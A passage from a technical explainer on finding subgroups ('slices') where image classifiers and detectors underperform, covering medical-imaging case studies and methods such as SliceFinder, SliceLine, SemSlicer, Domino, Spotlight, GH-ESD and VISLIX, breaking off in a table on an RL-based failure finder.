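The network missed 10% of the subtle fractures, five times its overall miss rate. These figures imply that it missed about 12 fractures in total, about four of them subtle. Finding those four would have raised its overall sensitivity only from 0.981 to about 0.987. The groups' AUROCs did not differ significantly, but their sensitivities did at the threshold the network's developers had chosen. The ROC curves suggest that sensitivity would differ similarly at a range of other thresholds.

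The group on which a model performs poorly need not be rare. MURA is a collection of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands whose "normal" and "abnormal" labels come from radiologists' routine work. A later expert review found that the labels marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. A network trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Yet degenerative disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases and metal implants only 11%. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, which probably matters more than the number of training examples. The researchers doubt that this failure would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. They suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which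 would explain the poor labels.

The failure on collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) is much more worrying. The researchers found it by error auditing on CXR-14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing an existing model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then checked every collapsed-lung case in the test set for a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

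Missing a collapsed lung poses little risk to a patient with a drain, who has already been diagnosed and treated. An untreated collapse can kill, so detecting it could save the patient's life. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients who no longer needed the program. Hospitals take many X-rays of patients they are already treating, so making the test set more representative of hospital images would not have solved the problem.

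The drain may not explain the whole gap, because untreated collapses are often small and radiologists commonly miss them too. Not all models have this weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, a later study published on the website of the radiology company harrison.ai, tested another pneumothorax detector on several clinical subgroups. It counted an AUROC difference above 0.05 as clinically significant, and found that the detector was not significantly worse in any subgroup than on the whole test set.

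Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups around k centres, to test whether a program could have found the same subgroups. They took the network's embeddings of all the test images in one class, clustered them with k from 2 to 5, and looked for a pair of large clusters with very different error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, although the network did worst on that subgroup. The researchers also knew which subgroups to look for, and they leave open whether clustering would help someone who did not. Later methods, such as Domino, cluster the images in more elaborate ways.

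### Combining metadata

Many datasets come with metadata, which are recorded facts about each image, such as the time of day, the weather or the type of camera. An evaluator can combine these into a slice by requiring several at once:

time = night AND weather = rain AND object = cyclist

The number of possible slices grows very quickly. If attribute j has v_j values, a slice can either require one of them or leave the attribute open, which gives v_j + 1 options. For m attributes, the number of slices is

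(v₁ + 1)(v₂ + 1) … (v_m + 1) − 1,

where the −1 removes the case in which every attribute is open, which is the whole test set. If each attribute has four values, the numbers are as follows:

| Attributes recorded | All possible slices | Slices that use at most three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 124 |
| 10 | 9,765,624 | 8,440 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 76,080 |

Combining properties makes slices smaller. Suppose 20% of 10,000 street images were taken at night, 10% in rain, and 5% show a cyclist. If these properties are independent, only ten images show a cyclist on a rainy night. The real number may be lower, because fewer people cycle in the rain.

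Slices defined by a shared attribute also overlap, which makes them hard to interpret. If most of the night images also show distant objects, a detector may do badly on the night slice because the objects are far away. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, reports that most subgroup analyses treat race, age and imaging features as independent, although they are related. After allowing for these relations, the study found that a distorted tissue structure made misses more likely, while neither race nor breast density had a significant association with misses.

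### Pruning the search

The simplest search lists every slice, looks up the matching images and discards the slice if there are too few. *HiBug2* (2025), a method for finding slices with many errors, uses this as a baseline for faster searches. A faster search can skip some slices because adding a condition never makes a slice larger. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes this approach in frequent itemset mining, a family of algorithms that find frequent combinations. If only 40 images show fog and the minimum is 50, the algorithm can skip every slice that includes fog. With ten attributes of four values each, this removes almost two million of the 9.8 million slices at once.

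DivExplorer, a 2021 tool, uses frequent itemset mining to find slices on which a classifier performs unusually (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *VISLIX*). It skips only slices below a minimum size, so it finds every weak slice above that size. However, the skipped slices are the rarest ones, and the evaluator doesn't learn how the model performed on them.

SliceFinder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, looks for slices that are large, easy to describe and clearly worse than the rest of the data. It measures how much worse by the effect size,

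φ = √2 × (L_S − L_R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²),

where L_S and L_R are the model's average losses on the slice and on the rest of the data, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances of those losses. An effect size of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. SliceFinder starts with slices that have a single condition. If a slice's effect size is above a chosen threshold and the difference passes a statistical test, SliceFinder reports the slice and does not divide it further. It adds another condition only to the slices that did not qualify.

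SliceFinder does not subdivide a slice it has already reported. This saves time and keeps the descriptions short, but it can hide a worse slice inside a bad one. Suppose a detector misses 20% of objects at night and 5% at other times. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the effect size is 0.47, above the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in some experiments. SliceFinder would report "night" and never check cyclists at night, even if the detector missed 60% of them. Rare values can also be lost before the search starts. When an attribute has too many values, SliceFinder keeps the most frequent ones and groups the rest as "other values", so wheelchairs might be grouped with strollers and scooters.

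Chung and colleagues tested SliceFinder on artificial data and on tables of census records and credit card transactions, not on images. They created weak slices by changing labels at random and checked whether the program could find them. SliceFinder was more accurate than a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping slices, and far more accurate than k-means clustering, whose clusters had an average effect size of about zero on the real data.

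### SliceLine's trade-off between error and size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, combine error and size in one score, so their program can rank a small slice with many errors against a larger one with fewer. For a slice S of a dataset with n examples, the score is

score(S) = α × (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1).

Here ē_S is the average error on the slice, ē is the average error on the whole dataset, and |S| is the number of examples in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with high average error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The evaluator chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between the two terms. The whole dataset has a score of zero, so only slices with a positive score are of interest.

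Suppose that a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 images wrong, and compare two slices:

| Slice | Images | Error rate | Score with α = 0.95 | Score with α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 15% | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| Q | 100 | 30% | −0.20 | 3.96 |

Slice P has the higher score with α = 0.95, where slice Q does not qualify, but slice Q comes first with α = 0.99. Setting α to 0.95 also excludes any slice of fewer than 28 images, because it cannot have a positive score even if the classifier gets every image wrong. An evaluator looking for tail cases therefore needs a high α, which will also bring up more small slices on which the classifier did badly by chance.

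SliceLine can skip slices because adding a condition cannot increase the number of images or errors. Suppose that the rain slice contains 30 errors and the minimum size is 100 images. Any slice that adds conditions to "rain" and meets the minimum size has at most 30 errors among at least 100 images, so its score can be no higher than slice Q's. With α = 0.95, that score is −0.20, so SliceLine can skip every slice that combines rain with something else. It still finds the highest-scoring slices exactly, unlike a search that stops at the first bad slice. Sagadeeva and Boehm tested it on real tabular datasets for regression and classification.

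### Labelling images for the search

SliceFinder, SliceLine and DivExplorer need a table with a row for each example and a column for each attribute. Most image datasets don't have one, so someone has to create it.

Evaluators can pay people to label factors of variation, the ways pictures of the same kind of object differ. ImageNet-X does this for ImageNet, with labels for factors such as pose, lighting and whether something blocks the view. The same labels apply to every class, so an evaluator can collect all the badly lit objects into one slice. If a model gets 12% of all pictures wrong and 30% of the badly lit ones, its error rate on that slice is 2.5 times its overall rate. But labelling a factor does not add examples of it, and hardly any of the labelled pictures in the viewing-time study had another object blocking the view.

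A model can do the labelling more cheaply. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start with a list of properties that safety experts consider relevant, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and occlusion level. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, then assigns each image a value for each property, and SliceLine searches the resulting table. The researchers tested the method on artificial and real images.

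CLIP makes mistakes, especially on pedestrians who are distant, badly lit or heavily hidden. These mistakes mix the slice with the rest of the data and usually make the difference look smaller. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let e₁ be the model's error rate on images that CLIP puts in the slice and e₀ its error rate on the others. Let p₁ be the share of CLIP's "in" labels that are right and p₀ the share of its "out" labels that are right. The corrected error rate for the slice is then

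(e₁ p₀ − e₀ (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1).

Suppose a detector misses 20% of the pedestrians whom CLIP labels as wearing dark clothes and 10% of the others. If 70% of the "dark" labels (p₁) and 90% of the other labels (p₀) are right, the corrected miss rate for dark clothes is (0.18 − 0.03) / 0.6 = 25%, where 0.6 is p₁ + p₀ − 1. The corrected rate for everyone else is 8.3%, so the real gap is about 17 points instead of 10. If p₁ + p₀ = 1, CLIP's labels contain no information about clothing, and the formula divides by zero.

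The evaluator needs some correct labels to estimate p₁ and p₀. The formula also assumes that the detector does equally well whether or not CLIP labels an image correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. A pedestrian in deep shadow is hard for both CLIP and the detector, so the people CLIP leaves out of a slice may be the ones the detector misses most often. The full version of their formula includes terms for this difference, but estimating them takes a lot of human labelling.

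### Slices from a written criterion

With a language model, an evaluator can define a slice in a few words without first listing attributes and values. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that does this, and tests it on text. The user enters a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into the question "Is the text related to Muslim?" GPT-4 Turbo, a large model, answers the question for eight example texts. The tool gives these texts and answers to FLAN-T5, a smaller and cheaper model, which then answers the question for every text in the dataset. The slice consists of the texts for which FLAN-T5 answers yes.

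A keyword search is a poor way to build a slice. When the researchers searched hotel reviews for the word "location", they found 6% of the reviews about the hotel's location. After reading almost a third of the reviews about location, they wrote a better search with terms such as "walk" and "far from", which found 65% of them.

A slice should include every example that fits its criterion and no others. An incomplete slice can hide failures. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 cyclists at night. If the labelling model labels only the 50 clearest cyclists, and the detector misses four of those, the measured miss rate is 8% instead of 20%.

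Yang, Hong and colleagues compared SemSlicer's slices with 26 existing slices from four text datasets. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a slice scores well only if it is both complete and correct. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a version with questions edited by a person averaged 75.9%. Scores for individual slices ranged from 97% for book reviews to 30% for comments about men.

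Some of SemSlicer's apparent errors were mistakes in the existing human labels. The researchers looked at 40 texts in four of its least precise slices that, according to those labels, didn't belong there. They judged that 24 did belong, such as a comment about "scripture" in the slice on Christians. The researchers were judging their own tool, but this still suggests that the F1 scores for these slices are too low.

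Even inaccurate slices were good enough to find large weaknesses. The researchers ran existing classifiers on the texts and found that accuracy was significantly below average on seven of the 26 correct slices. SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven, with one false alarm. For comments about women, SemSlicer's slice had an F1 score of only 42.5%, yet the classifier's accuracy was 89.4% on that slice and 87.3% on the correct one, both well below the average of 93.5%. However, this result rests on only seven slices, and most of the weaknesses were large. A slice this inaccurate could easily hide a small weakness.

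The criterion itself can also be wrong. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about differences in power between men and women, and a second attempt with that criterion worked better.

With SemSlicer, sorting 6,000 comments cost $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators. SemSlicer used GPT-4 Turbo and FLAN-T5, which are now old, and newer models may well be more accurate. VISLIX applies a similar idea to images by letting users of an object detector define a slice with a text query. SemSlicer's results on text are not evidence of how well this works on images, because a comment about women usually contains words that reveal its subject, while a cyclist in the dark may be only a few grey pixels.

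### Predicting missing metadata

Hospitals often remove or never record the metadata that an evaluator would need. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, describe a method called CAPRA, which estimates the missing values from the images themselves. It works like this:

1. The researchers choose the attributes that matter, such as age group, sex, camera or image quality.
2. For each attribute, a model predicts the value from the image.
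3. CAPRA adjusts these predictions on a small set of images whose metadata are known, so that a stated probability of 70% is right about 70% of the time.
4. It groups images by the predicted values, keeps the probabilities so that an uncertain image does not count fully towards one group, and leaves out groups that are too small.

Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on retinal photographs, close-up images of skin lesions and chest X-rays. They compared its groups with those of ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image areas that influenced a model's answer. For each dataset, they measured how well the groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to the model's failures. They also measured the performance gap between groups, which can be compared with the gap between the true groups.

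| | Retina | Skin | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, CAPRA | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Agreement, ExMap | 37.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% |
| Gap between CAPRA's groups | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| Gap between ExMap's groups | 36.3 | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| Gap between the true groups | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |

CAPRA's groups matched the recorded attribute much better than ExMap's on two of the three datasets, but they gave inaccurate estimates of the performance gap between groups. They overestimated the gap on retinas and chest X-rays, though by less than ExMap's did, and showed only a third of the true gap on skin lesions. Li and colleagues count a smaller gap as better, but on skin lesions it would have led an evaluator to badly underestimate the problem. CAPRA is therefore more useful for deciding which attribute to investigate than for measuring the size of the gap.

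Most of the benefit on the retina photographs came once 2% to 5% of the images had metadata. Li and colleagues warn that the predicted values are not true metadata and that CAPRA needs testing at more hospitals. Their only external test was on retina photographs from a handheld camera.

### Properties that nobody recorded

CAPRA can fill in a patient's age group only if someone has decided that age group matters and recorded it for at least a few patients. Similarly, SliceLine needs table columns to search, and SemSlicer needs a criterion. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* accordingly recommends metadata that identify every relevant subset. But Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to foresee all the important slices, and they note that recorded attributes miss situations such as a car behind a tree. Koopman's team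 would have needed a column for clothing colour to find the detector's trouble with people in bright yellow, and few people would have thought to add one before seeing the errors.

Error auditing depends less on foresight, but the expert still has to recognise what the errors have in common. The labels in CXR-14 cover only 14 chest diseases, so no combination of them could have separated patients with a drain from those without one. The radiologist noticed the missing drains because doctors know what a drain looks like and what it means for the patient. Someone without medical training could have seen only a thin tube in some of the X-rays.

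## How do algorithms find slices that nobody has named?

The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains had to look through a model's mistakes image by image. Slice discovery methods try to automate this search. They take labelled images and a model's answers, and return groups of similar images on which the model does badly, so nobody has to list attributes beforehand. Someone usually still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

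### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem formally. Let X be an image and Y its correct label. The data contain k slices, which may overlap, and each corresponds to a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. S_j is 1 if an image belongs to slice j and 0 if it does not. A classifier h has degraded performance on slice j if

E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S_j = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S_j = 0] − ε.

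This is the earlier definition of an underperforming slice, written in symbols. E is the expected value, ε is the margin, and ℓ scores a single answer, for instance 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

A slice discovery method receives the classifier and n labelled images, but not the values of S_j. It returns functions ψ, each of which takes an image with its label and gives 1 (in the group) or 0 (outside it). The method succeeds if, for every true slice u, it returns some function v such that

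P(S_u = 1 | ψ_v(X, Y) = 1) > β,

where β is another threshold. In words, a large enough share of the images in the group must belong to the true slice.

This condition requires precision but not recall, so a method succeeds even if it returns only ten of the 400 photographs in a slice. Ten examples may well be enough for a person to recognise the pattern, but the error rate on them can be misleading, as it can for any incomplete slice.

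### From images to groups

Most methods follow the same steps, which Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, set out for medical images:

1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each image into an embedding. Many methods use the embeddings of the classifier under test.
2. **Reduce dimensions.** An embedding often has hundreds of numbers, which makes clustering difficult, so an algorithm compresses it to fewer, sometimes only one or two.
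3. **Cluster.** The usual choice is a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as coming from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It estimates the centre and spread of each cloud, and the probability that each image belongs to it.
4. **Rank.** The method sorts the clusters by how badly the classifier does on them.
5. **Describe.** A person or another model works out what the images in the worst clusters share.

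These methods can miss a slice at any step. If the embeddings of X-rays with and without a chest drain are nearly the same, no clustering algorithm can separate them. If the method allows only a few large clusters, a small slice gets merged into one of them.

Ranking clusters is also difficult because a small cluster can score badly by chance. Olesen and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's confidence and the right answer (1 or 0), so higher scores are worse. For a patient who has the disease, a confidence of 0.3 gives a squared difference of 0.7² = 0.49, while a confidence of 0.9 gives only 0.01. To account for chance, they recompute each cluster's score on many random resamples of its images and discard the lowest 2.5% of the results. The worst cluster is the one whose lowest remaining score is highest.

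The researchers applied their method to a classifier for atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung loses its air. After looking at the clusters where the classifier did best and worst, they suspected that ECG cables, the wires of a heart monitor, explained the difference, so they checked 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the checked images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the cables as a sign of disease. The researchers had to label only a few hundred images for cables, not the whole collection.

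Olesen and colleagues also found that chest drains explained much of the gap in classifier performance between men and women that earlier studies had reported. In one collection, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs differed significantly between the sexes, but not after the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both.

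### Domino

Domino, a method from Eyuboglu and colleagues, uses embeddings from CLIP or a similar model. CLIP gives an image and its description similar embeddings, so Domino can compare a group of images directly with words.

To form the groups, Domino uses a mixture model of three things: an image's embedding z, its correct label y and the classifier's answer ŷ. It looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising

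Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × [P(y_i | S_j) × P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ,

where i runs over the images and j over the groups. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and answers matter. If γ is 0, they drop out, and Domino simply clusters images by appearance. If γ is very large, images with the same label and the same answer tend to end up together, however different they look. In between, a group might consist of pictures of empty sky in which the classifier wrongly detected a bird.

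To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, and returns the closest match from thousands of phrases. Without the subtraction, the best description of almost any group of bird photographs would be "bird". If none of the phrases names the slice, the description can only be approximate.

Nobody knows every slice on which a real model does poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices in 1,235 test cases built from celebrity faces, ImageNet pictures, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some cases used trained classifiers, and others used artificial answers with errors scattered at random outside the planted slice. They included artificial answers because a trained classifier may have other weaknesses, and a method would get no credit for finding those. For the ordinary photographs, the researchers also counted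 how often Domino's description included the slice's name or a synonym.

| Why the classifier does badly on the slice | How the researchers planted it | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | It makes up 1% to 10% of its class | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Misleading correlation | The label tends to occur with another attribute | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 1% to 30% of the subclass's labels are wrong | 39.0% | 48.7% |

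Domino found 36% of all the slices that researchers had planted, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed nearly two thirds, even though the researchers had planted only kinds of weakness they already knew about.

Domino's advantage came partly from using embeddings from a separate network instead of the classifier's own. Methods were scored by the share of their ten top-ranked images that belonged to the planted slice. With trained classifiers on ordinary photographs, CLIP's embeddings did no better than those of BiT, a network trained only on images, but both beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 points. Domino's mixture model also helped. Given the same CLIP embeddings as other methods, it scored 64% on rare and wrongly labelled slices, about twice the next-best method's score. For misleading correlations, sorting the images by correct label and the classifier's answer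 worked better than the mixture model.

Domino's later results vary widely by benchmark. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that it scored 100% on Waterbirds and 90% on CelebA by the same measure, but only 24% to 27% on NICO++, a collection in which they tied many kinds of object to particular backgrounds. FACTS, a newer clustering method, scored 56% to 62% on NICO++. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that a tool like Domino can give developers a false sense of security, and say that developers should still run ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative data.

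### Spotlight

A mixture model divides all the images into groups, including those on which the classifier does well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search for one region of high loss at a time. They place a "spotlight" with centre μ among the classifier's embeddings, and give image i, with embedding x_i, the weight

k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0).

An image at the centre has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero with distance. A larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. With τ = 0.25, an image at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75 and one at distance 2 has none. The algorithm moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss,

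Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, subject to Σ k_i ≥ S,

where ℓ_i is the loss on image i. Without the minimum S, the spotlight would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. After each search, the algorithm reduces the losses of the images it has just found, so that the next spotlight lands somewhere else.

The researchers tested Spotlight on a network that predicted people's gender from photographs in FairFace, a collection of face images. The five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly covered faces, Black people in poor light, and Asian people, although the algorithm had no labels for age, race or pose. By contrast, the individual images with the highest losses were a jumble of blurred, dark and badly framed faces.

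On ImageNet, the spotlights covered groups of related classes, such as tools, dogs, and animals hidden among green plants. An older method, GEORGE, could not have found these groups because it clusters each class separately. Domino's mixture model can combine classes, but it tends to form groups with the same labels and predictions, so it works best when the errors in a slice are all of one kind. Spotlight measures errors only by the size of the loss.

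Spotlight's minimum group size limits which rare cases it can find. d'Eon and colleagues set this minimum, S, to 2% of the images, because the groups were hard to interpret at 0.1% and too mixed at 10%. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that means a total weight of at least 1,000. A slice of 100 images could supply at most a tenth of that weight, even if the classifier got every image wrong. Results on chest X-rays were ambiguous. On the photographs, the researchers judged by eye whether the groups made sense, so their examples do not show how often someone else would draw the right conclusion.

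### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class, they took four groups of images from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four made up of random errors. Each student saw 12 of the 60 groups without knowing their source, and three students saw each group. The students looked at the top 20 images in a group, wrote down where they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that fitted their description.

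The researchers then checked each of the 180 hypotheses by using CLIP to search for other images that matched its description. They went through the results by hand and kept up to 40 images for each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of the whole class. They gave no verdict on 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

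| Source of the group | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's could have been due to chance. The excluded hypotheses presumably included many of the rarest groups, so these percentages may not hold for rare cases. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and three different descriptions for 30%.

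Coherent groups were no more likely than groups overall to lead to a correct hypothesis. The correlation between the number of fitting images and the size of the accuracy gap was only 0.08. When at least 15 of a group's 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods.

An algorithm that favors errors can easily find a group of images that suggests a weakness the detector doesn't have. Suppose a detector misses the train in 200 of 1,000 photographs, or 20%. Snow appears in 200 of the photographs, and the detector misses the train in 40 of those, which is also 20%. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors might return 20 snowy photographs, including 18 in which the detector missed the train. The group is coherent, the misses are real, and the miss rate is 90%, but the algorithm has left out nearly all the snowy photographs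 in which the detector found the train. A company that relied on this group might spend a winter collecting pictures of trains in snow, even though the detector does no worse in snow than it does overall.

Johnson and colleagues think this kind of selection explains their result. They suggest that tools should let users search for counterexamples, such as snowy photographs in which the detector succeeded. The evaluator also needs to test the hypothesis on new data.

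Descriptions can also mislead when a separate model writes them. CLIP plays no part in the classifier's decision, so its description may mention something the classifier doesn't use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then compute the diagnosis from them. The method selects the concepts that most affect the diagnosis, clusters the errors by the classifier's scores for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which errors belong to it.

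The descriptions therefore refer to the classifier's own calculation, but the method works only for classifiers of this design. Someone must supply or generate the concepts before training, so the method cannot identify a cause that is missing from the list. Because it clusters only errors, it could also produce the same kind of false lead as in the snowy trains example.

### Slices of objects and relations

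A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector may find eleven cars in a street scene and miss a twelfth behind a bus. An embedding of the whole image is the same for all twelve cars, so it cannot separate the missed one from the rest. Marking the whole image as an error does not help, because it associates the miss with everything else in the scene.

Giving each object its own tags solves only part of the problem. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not reveal whether the person is in front of the bicycle or behind it. Other failures depend on a resemblance, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe slices in whole phrases and apply them to individual objects. Their method, GH-ESD, generates hypotheses and then tests them:

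1. A language model receives a description of the task and lists situations that are likely to be difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes regions in a sample of the images. The language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into further hypotheses.
3. For each object and each hypothesis, the vision-language model receives the image, the object's box and the question whether the hypothesis fits. The matching score is its probability of "yes" relative to "no".
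4. GH-ESD keeps the objects with a score above 0.5 and tests whether the detector makes more errors as the score rises.

Suppose the detector misses 10% of the bicycles that score around 0.6 for "partly hidden by a person" and 40% of those that score around 0.9. The miss rate rises by 0.3 as the score rises by 0.3, so the slope is 1. GH-ESD sorts the objects by score, computes the slope within a sliding window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. In the paper's examples, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors did not rise consistently. There were too few examples of cars heavily hidden by trees to decide, which is likely to happen with any very rare slice.

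Taking the steepest slope is risky because a window may contain as few as five objects. If their scores run from 0.90 to 0.94 in equal steps and the detector misses the last two by chance, the slope is 30. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation between score and error. It did about equally well, even after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, so their results do not seem to depend on windows that are steep by chance.

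To test such methods, the researchers built the Grounded Error Slice Dataset (GESD) from about 12,000 images in COCO, KITTI and a collection of faces. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model, pooled the errors, and had three experienced researchers define 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices and correcting their outlines. The researchers then corrected the models' output for every object outside these slices. This makes scoring clear, but it makes the search easier than in practice, where systematic errors are mixed with unrelated ones.

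On the detection slices, 73% of the objects GH-ESD ranked in its top ten belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which combines tags. For the top five, the two were almost equal when HiBug2 used the same language model. GH-ESD produced 102 slices and HiBug2 produced 3,666. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 74% of GH-ESD's slices to be related to a true slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's, but it had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgments may be biased towards them.

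Most of GH-ESD's success came from difficulties that a language model can guess without seeing the data. It scored 62% with only those hypotheses, 21% with only hypotheses drawn from the images, and 73% with both. The method is therefore better at checking plausible suspicions than at finding failures nobody would have thought of, such as trouble with people in bright yellow clothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic hypotheses may be incomplete, and that statistics cannot reveal a failure with too few examples in the test set.

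### VISLIX

VISLIX can also start with a detector's errors and look for explanations afterwards. For each false positive and missed object, it makes one embedding of the box and another of an area twice its size. The larger area can help explain the error. In one example, it shows that three barrels mistaken for a car are in a motorcycle's sidecar. VISLIX then joins the two embeddings, compresses the result to ten numbers and looks for dense clusters, leaving out isolated errors.

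VISLIX clusters errors and then adds correct detections whose embeddings lie close to each cluster, because a group containing only errors would always have an error rate of 100%. It computes precision and recall from the errors and correct detections together. To explain a cluster, a vision-language model answers questions about each error, such as what the weather is like and whether something blocks the view. GPT-3.5, an old language model, asks up to ten more questions and then summarises the likely causes.

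Yan and colleagues gave VISLIX to six engineers and researchers who worked on driver assistance and automated driving. They tested it on detectors for cars, people, chairs and dogs in PASCAL VOC photographs. VISLIX found 13 slices for the car detector, including scenes at airports and scenes with motorcycles, where the precision was only 12%. For the person detector, it missed a slice of pictures of people with horses, where the precision was 32%. An expert found this slice by noticing an unmarked dense area on the map of errors and selecting it by hand.

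The experts could also test their own ideas. One searched for cars in snow and got a slice with 5 false positives, 8 misses, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. These figures imply that the detector found only three of the eleven real cars in the slice (3/8 = 0.38 and 3/11 = 0.27). The expert concluded that snow-covered cars and poor visibility could affect the detector. This is a reasonable suspicion, but eleven cars provide very little evidence for it.

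Some of VISLIX's explanations were wrong. For one slice, it reported that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the detector had probably found only part of a real dog lying among them. It also attributed some false chair detections to fabric and reflective surfaces, and missed that the detections covered only tiny patches of the picture. Telling the model how small the boxes were did not reliably help. Evaluators looking for errors on small objects should therefore check object size directly.

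### A model that learns to find failures

Clustering can only find failures in a fixed set of questions and answers. People can ask a vision-language model any question about a picture, but most possible questions aren't in any test set. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to ask questions that the first one gets wrong. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward.

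The questioner looks at a picture and writes questions, the model under test answers them, and a third model, the verifier, judges both. The reward for a question is

a × (d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid, meaning that it is grammatical, cannot be answered without the picture and has one clear answer, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the answer is correct. A question is therefore rewarded only if it is valid and the answer is wrong, and an invalid question is penalized. The constants a and b set the sizes of the reward and the penalty. The term d₁ is larger if the question differs from those the model has already got wrong on the same picture. The term d₂ is 1 / (1 + m), where m is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words, so d₂ is 0.01 for a question beginning "How many" when 99 such questions are already stored.

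Jain and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 COCO pictures. The questioner and the model under test were both copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The share of the questioner's valid questions that led to a wrong answer rose from 32.2% before training to 47.6% after. The best competing method, which bases its second round of questions on the model's first answers, reached 39.9%. Late in training, the questions became convoluted, for example identifying a traffic light by its position relative to a train and a stop sign. A wrong answer to such a question may reflect trouble with the wording as well as with the picture.

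The terms for diversity lowered the failure rate but made the results more informative:

| Reward | Valid questions answered wrongly | Distinct skills tested | Variety of opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without d₁ and d₂ | 66.7% | 108 | 0.16 |
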